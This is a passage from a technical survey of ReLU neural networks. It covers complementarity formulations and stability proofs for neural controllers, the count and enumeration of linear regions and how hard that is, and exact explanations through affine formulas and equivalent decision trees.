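Other LCPs can have several solutions or none. With a single variable and F = −1, for example, w = q − λ. If q = 1, both λ = 0 and λ = 1 are solutions. If q = −1, there are none, because w is negative for every λ ≥ 0.

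An LCP has exactly one solution for every q if F is a P-matrix, meaning that all its principal minors are positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix that remains after we delete some rows and the columns with the same numbers. The matrix of a ReLU network is triangular with ones on the diagonal, and it keeps this form after such deletions. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so every principal minor is 1.

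The P-matrix condition matters more for implicit networks, in which neurons can feed back into themselves or into earlier neurons. Their outputs solve v = max(0, Wv + c), where W holds the weights between neurons and c depends on the input. This is an LCP with F = I − W. The case F = −1 describes a single neuron that feeds back into itself with weight 2. *Implicit Deep Learning* (2019) shows that, for a triangular W, the solution is always unique if and only if every diagonal entry of W is below 1.

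Calafiore and El Ghaoui use a simpler test that also covers other activation functions. They replace the entries of W by their absolute values and require the largest eigenvalue to be below 1. Passing this test guarantees a unique solution, but some networks with a unique solution fail it. For example, a single ReLU with weight −3 on itself fails, although F is then 4 and the solution is unique.

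### A robot and its controller as one system

Roboticists already use linear complementarity problems (LCPs) to model contact. A floor can push a foot but not pull it, so the contact force is never negative. The gap between foot and floor is never negative either, and the force can be positive only when the gap is zero. Friction can be described similarly. In a linear complementarity system, the next state is an affine function of the current state, the control input and the contact forces, and the forces solve an LCP that depends on the current state and the control input.

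If a ReLU network computes the control input, its neurons satisfy an LCP as well. Aydinoglu and colleagues stack the two problems so one vector λ holds both the contact forces and the neuron outputs. The robot and its controller become a single complementarity system, without approximation, and methods for analysing contact apply to the network too.

One such method proves stability, meaning roughly that the system returns to its target after a disturbance. It looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive away from the target and falls at every step. Aydinoglu and colleagues search for one that is quadratic in the state and λ together. A system with one state s and one ReLU shows why λ helps:

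next s = −2s + 1.75λ, where λ = max(0, s).

Starting from −1, the state goes to 2, −0.5, 1 and −0.25, halving in size every two steps. No multiple of s² can be a Lyapunov function, because s² rises from 1 to 4 in the first step. But V = 8s² − 7λ² equals 8s² for negative states and s² for positive ones, and it halves at every step from any starting point. Here it takes the values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. A network with 20 neurons can have about a million activation patterns, but a single quadratic in the state and λ can still reduce to different formulas for different patterns without anyone listing them.

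Aydinoglu and colleagues use linear matrix inequalities to find V. These require that certain symmetric matrices, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, have no negative eigenvalues. The search is a convex problem, for which efficient solvers exist. The complementarity conditions imply that some products, such as λᵢwᵢ, are zero and that others, such as λᵢwⱼ, are non-negative. The solver searches for a V and a weighted sum of these products such that the decrease in V is at least the sum for all values of the variables, including values that no real trajectory takes. On a real trajectory the sum cannot be negative, so V cannot increase, and an extra term in the inequality makes V strictly decrease.

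The translation into a complementarity system is exact, but the test applied to it is only sufficient for stability. A stable system can fail the test because no weights satisfy the stricter requirement, even though V decreases along every real trajectory, or because the system has no quadratic Lyapunov function of this kind.

### What the stability test has proved

Aydinoglu and colleagues tried the test on four simulated systems. Each controller adds the output of a network with two layers of ten neurons to that of a standard linear controller.

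| System | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mass pushed by a force | Stable | 1.1 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart between soft walls | Stable from every starting state | 1.7 s |
| Box sliding with friction | Converges to a region around the target | 1.6 s |
| Five carts that push on one another | Converges to a region around the target | 2.1 s |

The box can't be shown to reach its target, because friction may hold it still a short distance away. The box's friction matrix isn't a P-matrix, so several sets of contact forces may be possible in the same state, and the proof covers all of them. For the five carts, no function of the state alone passed the test, so the function had to depend on λ as well. Aydinoglu and colleagues note that a function of the state alone might still meet the original stability conditions, which the test replaces with stricter ones.

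The proof for the pole covers every starting state of a linearised model that advances in steps of a tenth of a second. A real pole follows the linear equations only near upright, so the proof gives little information about a pole that has fallen far to one side.

Memory limits the method to small networks. The solver took 2.1 seconds with 20 neurons and 195 seconds with 60. With 100 neurons, it ran out of memory on a machine with 8 gigabytes but finished in 1,365 seconds on one with 16. With 140, it ran out of memory on the 16-gigabyte machine too. The number of unknowns can grow with the square of the number of neurons.

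### Less cautious certificates

Later work tries to reduce the number of stable systems that fail the test. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic inequality that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. Only ReLU and its mirror image min(0, z) satisfy them all, so the full set loses almost no information. But using it means checking that certain quadratic expressions are non-negative for all non-negative inputs, which is hard in general. Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace this check with a stricter one that a solver can handle, so a stable system can still fail the test. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026), they add inequalities that link several time steps. They prove that linking more steps never worsens the best bound on how strongly the system amplifies disturbances,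 and they get tighter bounds on a small example.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui give an example where we can measure how conservative the certificate is. Their system grows by 20% per step without control, and its controller has two neurons that feed back into each other. The certificate proves that the total cost of bringing the system to rest is at most 1.30 times the square of the starting state, while the exact figure is 1.07. They warn that such tests can be especially conservative for ReLU controllers of systems that are unstable without control.

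Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. One example has two states, a and b, which change at the rates −a + ab and −b. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, handle such systems by training a ReLU network to be the Lyapunov function. Their program splits the network into its linear pieces. The function is affine on each piece, so the program can check that it is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The program then checks that the function decreases along trajectories of the original nonlinear equations, and feeds any violation back into training. For the system above, an early candidate with eight neurons had 16 pieces and failed on ten of them.

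This method avoids the loss from quadratic tests, but it must list the pieces. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment.

### When the input is free

In verification and design problems, the input is also unknown, so we can optimise over the input, λ and w together, subject to the complementarity conditions. This is a mathematical program with complementarity constraints. For each neuron, the allowed pairs of v and w lie on two half-lines that meet at a right angle, so the problem isn't convex. But it has no binary variables, and general nonlinear solvers can improve a solution step by step from a starting point.

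Such a solver can get stuck. Suppose we want the largest output of the example network when x and y lie between −1 and 1. The output is 0 at (−0.5, 0.5) and at every nearby point, so a solver that starts there finds no improvement in any direction and stops, although the maximum is 1. If we were searching for an output of at least 0.9, we would miss the counterexample (−1, −1). *LEVIS* (2024) warns that these solvers can even stop at points where a better direction exists.

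The points the solver finds are still useful, because every point that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a real run of the network. A point with a forbidden output is therefore a counterexample. Solvers allow small numerical errors, but we can run the network on the input to make sure. If the solver finds no counterexample, one may still exist.

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, compared this approach with integer programming. In one experiment, they looked for the smallest change to each of 100 images of handwritten digits that would make a classifier confidently classify it as a zero. Both solvers started from an image already classified as a zero, with a limit of one hour per image.

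| Hidden layers | Integer: mean time | Integer: proved optimal | Integer: mean change | Complementarity: mean time | Complementarity: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons | 1.8 s | 100 | 1.79 | 0.3 s | 1.80 |
| 100 neurons | 3,078 s | 16 | 2.16 | 23 s | 2.18 |
| 20 + 20 neurons | 106 s | 100 | 1.20 | 0.8 s | 1.22 |
| 100 + 100 neurons | 3,600 s | 0 | 54.83 | 57 s | 1.78 |

On the small networks, the complementarity solver came within 1% or 2% of the best possible change. On the largest, the integer solver failed to improve on its starting image in 58 of the 100 cases.

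Local optima were a bigger problem in other tests. When Yang and colleagues chose the settings of a car engine to minimise its emissions, some complementarity solutions were up to 10% worse than the best known. In ten versions of a problem about routing oil from wells, with deep networks, the complementarity solver took less than two seconds each time, while the integer solver found no solution in an hour. But a third method, which gave the nonlinear solver the network as a single function, found a better solution in five of the ten. Nothing in the complementarity solver's output would have shown that better solutions existed.

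### Recovering the integer program

To get a proof of optimality, we can turn the complementarity conditions back into an integer program. We bring back the bounds l and u on z, keep v ≥ 0 and w = v − z ≥ 0, and replace the product vw = 0 with

- v ≤ ua
- w ≤ −l(1 − a)

where a is the neuron's on/off binary. Substituting v − z for w gives the four big-M inequalities. The two translations therefore differ only in how they state that v or w is zero, but the binary version lets a solver use branch and bound.

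Li and colleagues combine the complementarity program with a separate method, β-CROWN, in a verifier that minimises the margin by which the correct class beats a rival. An input with a negative margin is a counterexample. The complementarity program finds low margins that the network attains, while β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin, and branching on neurons raises this bound. The verifier reports that the network is safe only if the lower bound is positive. It can also stop when the lowest margin found and the lower bound are close enough. It may then not determine whether the network is safe, so Li and colleagues class it as formally incomplete.

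On 100 colour photographs with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, the complementarity program found margins that were on average 0.003 above the true minimum. A standard gradient attack gave a usable value for only 42 of the photographs, and those values were on average 0.204 above the minimum. For problems with more than about 120 binary variables, integer programming was typically a hundred times slower than the complementarity program. This comparison covers only the search for low margins, because proving safety still depends on the lower bounds.

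## How many linear pieces does a ReLU network have, and can they be listed?

A list of a network's linear pieces, with the formula that holds on each, is an exact translation of the network. Computing one entry takes only a few matrix multiplications, but the full list can be far too long to write down, and even counting its entries can be intractable.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

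If we know which neurons in a layer are on, we can replace ReLU with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. With two hidden layers, no biases and weight matrices A₁, A₂ and A₃, the output is then

A₃ D₂ A₂ D₁ A₁ (x, y).

In the example network, A₁ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A₂ has the rows (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and A₃ is (1, −1, 1). For the pattern 110110, both D₁ and D₂ have the diagonal 1, 1, 0. We multiply from right to left:

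- A₁ gives x, y and −y, and D₁ turns these into x, y and 0.
- A₂ gives y − x, y and 0, which D₂ leaves unchanged.
- A₃ gives (y − x) − y + 0 = −x.

The six pre-activations are x, y, −y, y − x, y and 0. In this pattern, the first, second, fourth and fifth must be positive, and the third and sixth must be zero or negative. These conditions reduce to x > 0 and y > x, the wedge described earlier. Biases would only add constants to the formulas.

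Some patterns describe no input at all. The pattern 111111, for instance, would need both y and −y to be positive. Of the 64 conceivable patterns, seven occur:

| Pattern | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 010110 | x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 0 |
| 110110 | x > 0, y > x | −x |
| 110010 | x > 0, 0 < y ≤ x | −y |
| 101001 | x > 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 001001 | x ≤ 0, y < 0 | −y |
| 000000 | x ≤ 0, y = 0 | 0 |
| 100000 | x > 0, y = 0 | 0 |

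### Six definitions of a region

Two of these patterns hold only on a ray, and three of the others share the formula −y, so the six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues compare don't all give the same count:

| Definition | What counts as one region | Regions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set has full dimension (here, an area and not a ray) | 5 |
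| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with one formula on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected open set with one formula | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible connected closed set of full dimension with one formula | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest possible set of full dimension with one formula, connected or not | 3 |

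The count of 4 comes from the formula −y, which holds on a wedge of 225 degrees. This wedge isn't convex, so we need at least two convex pieces to cover it, for example by cutting along the negative y-axis. The last three counts can differ from one another for other functions. Stargalla and colleagues give a function with nine open connected regions, eight closed ones and seven affine ones.

They recommend no single definition. The first two depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can have different counts. These definitions suit software that works neuron by neuron, including integer programming and most enumeration programs. The other four depend only on the function. Convex regions are useful when every piece must be described by a list of inequalities. Open connected regions are useful for finding where the function bends, and affine regions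 for counting its different formulas.

Confusing the definitions has led to errors. In 2022, Wang published an algorithm for counting closed connected regions, but Stargalla and colleagues found that, after a small correction, it counts open connected regions instead. Below, "region" means a proper activation region unless stated otherwise.

### How fast the maximum grows with depth

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. With m neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

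C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. Three neurons and two inputs can give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, and randomly chosen weights and biases almost surely do. The first layer of the example network gives only four, because h2 and h3 switch along the same line.

Inside each of these regions, the pre-activations of the next layer are again affine, so that layer also cuts each region along hyperplanes. The bounds for the layers therefore multiply, and a network with L layers of m neurons has at most S^L regions, where S is the sum above. For a network with one input, S is m + 1, and the bound for layers of any width is the product of (width + 1) over all layers. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this product also bounds the number of regions along any straight line through a higher-dimensional input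 space.

Deep networks can come much closer to this kind of growth than shallow ones. Two neurons are enough to compute

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If we apply t to its own output, the graph has two peaks and four pieces between 0 and 1, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two neurons give 1,024 pieces, while the upper bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A single hidden layer with the same 20 neurons can't give more than 21. With two inputs, we can apply t to each separately, using four neurons per layer, and ten layers then divide the unit square into more than a million regions. Telgarsky published a construction of this kind in 2015.

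### Why typical networks have far fewer

For some years, theorists took such maxima as a sign of how much a deep network could do. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. They proved that a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, has on average at most

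(TN)ᵈ / d!

regions per unit of volume in any sufficiently large cube. T depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth doesn't appear in the formula.

The reason is easiest to see with one input, where a new region starts each time some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. A single neuron adds many regions only if its pre-activation rises and falls across zero many times. This is unlikely with moderate slopes and random biases, so a neuron in a late layer adds about as many regions as one in the first layer. The construction with t avoids this limit because its slope doubles with each layer and reaches 1,024 after ten.

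Hanin and Rolnick suggest Nᵈ / d! as a rule of thumb for the number of regions in the whole input space. A network with three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs should have about 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions, and their untrained networks started close to this number. When they trained the networks to memorise random labels, a task that should benefit from many regions, the count rose by only a small factor. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the increase will be small, since T could grow during training.

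Later exact counts agree with the rule fairly well. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, listed every region of small networks that they had trained on points from three clusters. The table compares their mean counts for five inputs and layers of 16 neurons with the rule of thumb and with the upper bound from the previous section:

| Hidden layers | Upper bound | N⁵ / 5! | Mean count |
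|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 8,738 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 47 million | 280,000 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.9 million | 5.0 million |

With four layers, the upper bound is more than 400 million times the actual count. But five million regions is still a lot for a network of 64 neurons, and the number the rule gives grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

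Training can raise or lower the number of linear regions. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square, with random labels, and counted the regions inside the square. All the networks started with about 1,150. After 50,000 passes through the data, those trained on 500 points had about 4,200 regions, and those trained on 10,000 points had about 40. The networks trained on 10,000 points had failed to form a useful decision boundary, so a low count can mean that a network has learned very little. The count can also fall as a network improves. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of regions near the data dropped late in training while the networks became more robust to adversarial changes.

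Qi and colleagues also measured how many neurons a network needs to learn a function with a given number of pieces. They used networks with three hidden layers and one input. For a function with 16 pieces, their bound requires at least 5 neurons, but the smallest network that learned it had 144. No network with up to 192 neurons learned a function with 24 pieces.

### How hard it is to count

A rule of thumb for average networks doesn't give the exact number of linear pieces in a particular one. Stargalla and colleagues show that the difficulty of counting them depends on the number of hidden layers and, in some cases, on the definition of a linear piece.

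A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region, under all six definitions. For the four definitions that depend only on the function, the algorithm groups the neurons that switch along the same hyperplane and checks whether their creases cancel out, as they do in max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would imply P = NP. The proof takes any set of hyperplanes through the origin and builds a network whose regions are the cells between them. Counting these cells was already known to be #P-hard.

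For networks with two or more hidden layers, deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. (Under the other two, the question is trivial, because a single first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight creates two regions.) Stargalla and colleagues prove the hardness result by turning a logical formula into a network, as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. A penalty term rules out fractional inputs, so the output has a small bump near each satisfying assignment and is zero everywhere else. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network is zero everywhere and has one region.

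The same proof shows that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one, though it takes only polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can check in general whether a compressed network is exactly equivalent to the original.

Approximating the number of regions is also hard. With three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues can give every bump at least 2ⁿ regions, where n is the number of inputs. A network built from an unsatisfiable formula then has one region, and a network built from a satisfiable formula has at least 2ⁿ + 1, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. An algorithm that always came within a smaller factor of the true count could tell these cases apart and so decide satisfiability, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do unless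 P = NP. For two hidden layers, they prove a slightly weaker result, with a nearly exponential factor. For one hidden layer, the question is open.

A program can count both kinds of activation region in exponential time but only polynomial space by going through all 2ᴺ patterns one at a time, testing each with linear programming and storing only the running total. Affine regions are harder because several patterns can share a formula, and storing every formula already found would take too much space. Stargalla and colleagues solve this by going through all possible formulas up to a certain size and checking whether some full-dimensional pattern produces each one. For convex regions, they leave open whether any counting algorithm always finishes.

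### Listing the regions

Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, build the list layer by layer. In outline, their method works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input domain as a single region.
2. Take the next neuron. In each region found so far, the states of all earlier layers are fixed, so the neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input.
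3. For each region, use a linear program to check whether the pre-activation takes both signs there. If it does, split the region in two. If not, record whether the neuron is on or off.
4. Repeat until no neurons are left.

In the example network, h1 splits the plane into left and right halves, and h2 splits each half again, which makes four quadrants. The neuron h3 switches along the same line as h2, so it adds no regions. The pre-activation of g1 is y − x in the upper right quadrant, so g1 cuts that quadrant along the diagonal. In the other three quadrants, the pre-activation never changes sign. Neither g2 nor g3 makes another cut, so the final list has five regions.

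Each region takes polynomial time to find, so the total running time depends mainly on the number of regions. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the worst-case running time is polynomial. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a layer-by-layer algorithm whose running time grows as n to the power of (hidden layers × inputs), times a polynomial in the size of the network. With four hidden layers and five inputs, the exponent of n in the first factor is 20.

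Drammis and colleagues ran their program on classifiers for handwritten characters, with two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons and images of up to 784 pixels. Because there are more inputs than neurons, nearly every combination of first-layer states can occur. The program processes each combination as a separate task on one of 99 processors. The largest networks had only 30 neurons but more than a hundred million regions. In one of them, a task took 43 seconds on average, so all 32,768 tasks would take about four hours across the 99 processors. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied the number of regions by about ten. If that rate continued, a network with two layers of 35 neurons would have about 10¹⁸ regions.

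Gaines and Bi instead move from region to region. They start with the pattern of any input and use linear programs to find which of its inequalities form sides of the region. Crossing a side flips the state of one neuron, and they add each new pattern to a queue of regions to examine. The method requires each side to belong to exactly one neuron, which is true for almost all choices of weights but not for the example network. In that network, crossing the line y = 0 flips four or five neurons at once, so a search that started at (1, 2) would never get below the line and would find only three of the five regions.

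Gaines and Bi also prove that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most twice as many sides as the network has inputs, however large the network is. In their lists for the networks with four layers and five inputs, 64 inequalities define each region, but on average fewer than ten of them form a side. Among about five million regions, the two furthest apart were only about 71 crossings from each other. For two networks with 128 neurons, they stopped the search after 8 million regions. One of these networks predicts house prices from eight inputs, and by the rule of thumb it would have more than a trillion regions.

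Verification can handle much larger networks, such as Tjeng and colleagues' photograph classifier, because it doesn't need the full list.

### One formula for all the pieces

A single formula can also describe all the pieces, since every ReLU network equals the difference of two functions that are each a maximum of affine functions. Mathematicians call this a tropical form, after tropical algebra, in which taking a maximum replaces addition and ordinary addition replaces multiplication.

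To find it, we write the value of every neuron as P − Q, where P and Q are both maxima of affine functions. ReLU preserves this form, because

max(0, P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q.

Weighted sums also preserve this form. A positive weight multiplies P and Q, and a negative weight multiplies them by its absolute value and swaps them. To add two maxima, we add every term of one to every term of the other and take the maximum of these sums.

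In the example network, g1 = max(0, y − h1), where h1 = max(0, x). The rule for ReLU gives

g1 = max(y, h1) − h1 = max(0, x, y) − max(0, x).

The output is g1 − y, and moving y into the second maximum gives

max(0, x, y) − max(y, x + y).

At (1, 2) this is 2 − 3 = −1, as before. The first maximum divides the plane into three parts, according to which of its terms is largest, and the second divides it along the line x = 0. Overlaying these divisions gives four pieces, with the formulas 0, −x, −y and −y. No division into convex regions has fewer pieces. Both maxima have a crease along the negative y-axis, but the creases cancel in the difference.

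According to Stargalla and colleagues, an algorithm by Piwek and colleagues uses tropical geometry to count regions exactly. But the tropical form can be as long as the list of regions. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, y) becomes max(0, x, y, x + y), which has four terms for two neurons. A sum of 20 such neurons, each with its own input, becomes a maximum of 2²⁰ terms, about a million, and none can be left out because each is the largest for some input.

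## Do the linear pieces, or an equivalent decision tree, explain the network's decisions?

Accounting for a single decision doesn't require the full list of regions. Running the network once gives the input's activation pattern, which determines the formula and the inequalities that hold in that input's region. For the example network at (1, 2), the formula is −x and the inequalities are x > 0 and y > x. This account is exact, but it covers only one region and helps only if the reader can interpret the coefficients.

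### The formula at one input

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a method called OpenBox. Inside a region, a classifier's scores are affine functions of the input, so the network acts there as a linear classifier. OpenBox reports that classifier's coefficients and the inequalities that bound the region. It does this for every training example and stores each region once.

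Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks with hidden layers of eight and two neurons that distinguished ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in small grey images. They compared it with LIME, a popular method that alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. OpenBox matched the network's probabilities exactly, as it does by construction. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. About half of the images had the same OpenBox explanation as their nearest neighbour, because both lay in the same region. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less alike.

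The coefficients were not always easy for a person to read. Drawn as an image, those for boots and bags highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. Chu and colleagues then trained new networks under a constraint that favours non-negative weights and sets many of them to zero. The new coefficients highlighted the coat's collar and the pullover's shoulders, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. The translation was exact in both cases, so the coefficients became more readable because of the training.

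In the constrained coat network, a single region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. The figures suggest that this division matters less than Chu and colleagues imply when they call it a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which the network sets aside a few hard-to-classify images so that one linear classifier can separate the rest. The region's classifier is right on 89.4% of its images, so if applied to all 8,000 it would be right on at least 88%. Logistic regression, also a linear classifier, got 84.7%. Setting aside 126 images can account for at most 1.6 percentage points of the gap, so most of it must come from a better linear classifier.

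OpenBox gives the formula that applies at an input and the region where it holds, but not what happens outside that region. For example, at (1, 2) the coefficient of y is zero, but if y drops to 0.5 the formula becomes −y, and then only y matters. OpenBox also finds only the regions that contain points from its data. In one test, 20,000 points in the plane fell into 266 regions of a network with 22 neurons, and a new point could still fall into another region.

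*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents Re3, a tool that uses the same calculation. Barua and colleagues apply it to networks with at most three hidden layers, of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, for tables of medical, sensor and email data, and to a convolutional network for images. Re3 also counts the active neurons, converts the coefficients into contributions to the final probability, and combines these contributions over many examples to rank the inputs. Barua and colleagues recommend using the formula to calculate exactly how the output would change if one input changed. This works only while the changed input stays in the same region. For example, if we raise x from 1 to 3 at (1, 2), the formula −x gives −3, but the network gives −2.

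To cover a range of inputs, a program has to find every region inside it. Dethise and Canini, in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, encode the network as a mixed-integer linear program and use a solver to find the activation patterns one at a time, excluding those already found. They then compute the formula and the boundaries for each pattern. A user can restrict the search, for instance to inputs that the network assigns to a particular class. They say the method does not scale to large models such as image classifiers, and they intend it for small networks whose inputs people can understand.

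### The example network as a decision tree

A list of regions has no order. A decision tree arranges the same kind of inequalities as a sequence of yes-or-no tests and puts a formula at the end of each path. The closed form max(−y, min(0, −x)) gives such a tree directly:

- If x > 0, the output is the larger of −y and −x. Test whether y > x. If so, the output is −x, and otherwise it is −y.
- If x ≤ 0, the output is the larger of −y and 0. Test whether y > 0. If so, the output is 0, and otherwise it is −y.

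A decision tree with three tests and four leaves describes the network on the whole plane, and each input goes through only two of the tests. No tree with linear tests can have fewer leaves, because every leaf covers a convex set and the function cannot be split into fewer than four convex pieces.

This tree came from the closed form, which we usually don't have. In the general construction, each level of the tree tests whether one neuron's pre-activation is positive. Tests for the first layer are the same on every path, but later tests depend on the earlier results. For instance, the pre-activation of g1 is y − x on the paths where x > 0 and y on the others. Once the tree has tested every neuron, the activation pattern is complete, and the leaf holds the affine formula for that pattern.

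With six neurons, the full tree has 64 leaves, and each further neuron doubles that number. If we cut the branches that no input can reach, six tests and seven leaves remain. The pruned tree is still nearly twice the size of the tree above, because three of its leaves share the formula −y and two others apply only when y is exactly zero.

### "Neural networks are decision trees"

Aytekin made this claim the title of a 2022 paper and offered the translation as a way to make networks interpretable. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give a more general proof that covers biases, convolutional and recurrent networks, and any piecewise linear activation function. Their construction is only approximate when the hidden layers use smooth activation functions. The claim is therefore true for ReLU networks, but such a network can still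 be a black box, because people find decision trees easy to read only when the trees are small and their tests are simple.

These trees are usually large. The full tree for a network with 96 hidden neurons has 2⁹⁶ leaves, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Most leaves are unreachable by any input, but the reachable ones can still number more than a hundred million, as the counts for 30-neuron character classifiers showed.

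Each test is also complicated, because it compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, as a neuron does, rather than checking one quantity such as blood pressure. For images with 784 pixels, a path of twenty tests involves 15,680 weights, and the formula in the leaf adds 784 more. A test at the top of the tree is a first-layer neuron, so it is as hard to interpret as that neuron. Monke and colleagues concede that their trees are too complex to understand directly.

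### Building only the paths that data take

RENTT, a program by Monke and colleagues, avoids building a tree of exponential size. It runs a data set through the network, records the activation patterns that occur, and builds only the branches that at least one example follows. Most of their networks had hidden layers of eight and four neurons, and the trees for these had between 39 and 398 nodes. The smallest tree came from a network that had learned the function |x| almost perfectly. One test and two leaves would be enough to describe |x|, but the tree is larger because it branches on the network's neurons.

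Their largest network had layers of 64 and 32 neurons and predicted forest type using a data set of 581,012 plots of land. The equivalent decision tree had 7,638,684 nodes, about 13 for every plot.

The resulting tree gives the same output as the network on every input whose activation pattern occurred in the data, even if the input itself did not. An input with a new pattern reaches a missing branch. The program could add that branch, but it needs the original network to do so, so the user has to keep the network.

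Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with an earlier program by Nguyen and colleagues on three small data sets. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and the older program's as that number to the power of 19. By extrapolation, RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 neurons. RENTT's growth was mild because the data sets contained only 150 flowers, 768 patients and 1,728 cars, and a tree built from 150 flowers can't have more than 150 leaves, however large the network. The timings measure how long it takes to trace a fixed set of examples through larger networks, which is far less than the time needed to translate those networks for all possible inputs.

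### A complete tree for a small controller

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) builds trees that match the network on every input. Like the programs that list regions, its algorithm uses linear programs to skip any split that would leave one side empty. The networks in the paper score a few possible actions and pick the one with the highest score. Once the tree has determined which neurons are active, it compares the scores, and a leaf is finished when the same action scores highest everywhere in it.

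They prove that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers if everything else is fixed. The exponent is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, and the bound doubles with every additional output. For a car with two inputs (position and velocity) and two hidden layers, the exponent is 4. For an image with 784 pixels and the same number of hidden layers, it would be 1,568.

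Chang and colleagues translated each of their controllers in under a minute and used the trees for verification, which doesn't require anyone to read them. One task was to prove that an underpowered car always reaches the top of a hill. With a solver that encodes all the time steps at once, verification exceeded the 60,000-second limit beyond 38 steps for a network with a single hidden neuron, and beyond 64 steps for its three-leaf tree. With a method that advances one or two steps at a time and encloses the possible states in boxes, the trees made verification up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for a pole balanced on a cart, a task with four inputs. They used their own solver and left a fuller comparison with specialised verifiers to later work. They would still use the network to drive the car, because deeper networks gave trees that were slower to run.

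### What is the true importance of an input?

Since RENTT's trees are hard to read, Monke and colleagues reduce each leaf to a score for each input. An input's effect is its coefficient in the region's formula, and its contribution is the coefficient times the input's value. They average these scores over a region or over the whole data set. They describe the result as "ground truth" and count it against LIME and SHAP that they give different numbers. (Getting the coefficients doesn't require a tree, as OpenBox and Re3 compute them from a single run of the network.)

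The coefficients are correct, but calling them the true importance presupposes a definition of importance. At (1, 2) the example network's formula is −x, so x contributes −1 and y contributes nothing. SHAP uses a different definition, which comes from game theory. It starts from a baseline, brings in the inputs one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0):

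| Input | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Neither x nor y changes the output alone, but together they lower it by 1, so each gets a score of −1/2. Both answers are exact. The coefficients describe small changes around (1, 2), while the SHAP scores describe the whole step from (0, 0).

Exact methods can also rank inputs differently. Dethise and Canini reject raw coefficients as a measure of importance because they depend on the scale of each input. They multiply each coefficient by the range over which the input normally varies, or by its standard deviation, whereas RENTT multiplies it by the input's current value. An input whose current value is zero therefore contributes nothing in RENTT, but it can still rank first by Dethise and Canini's measure.

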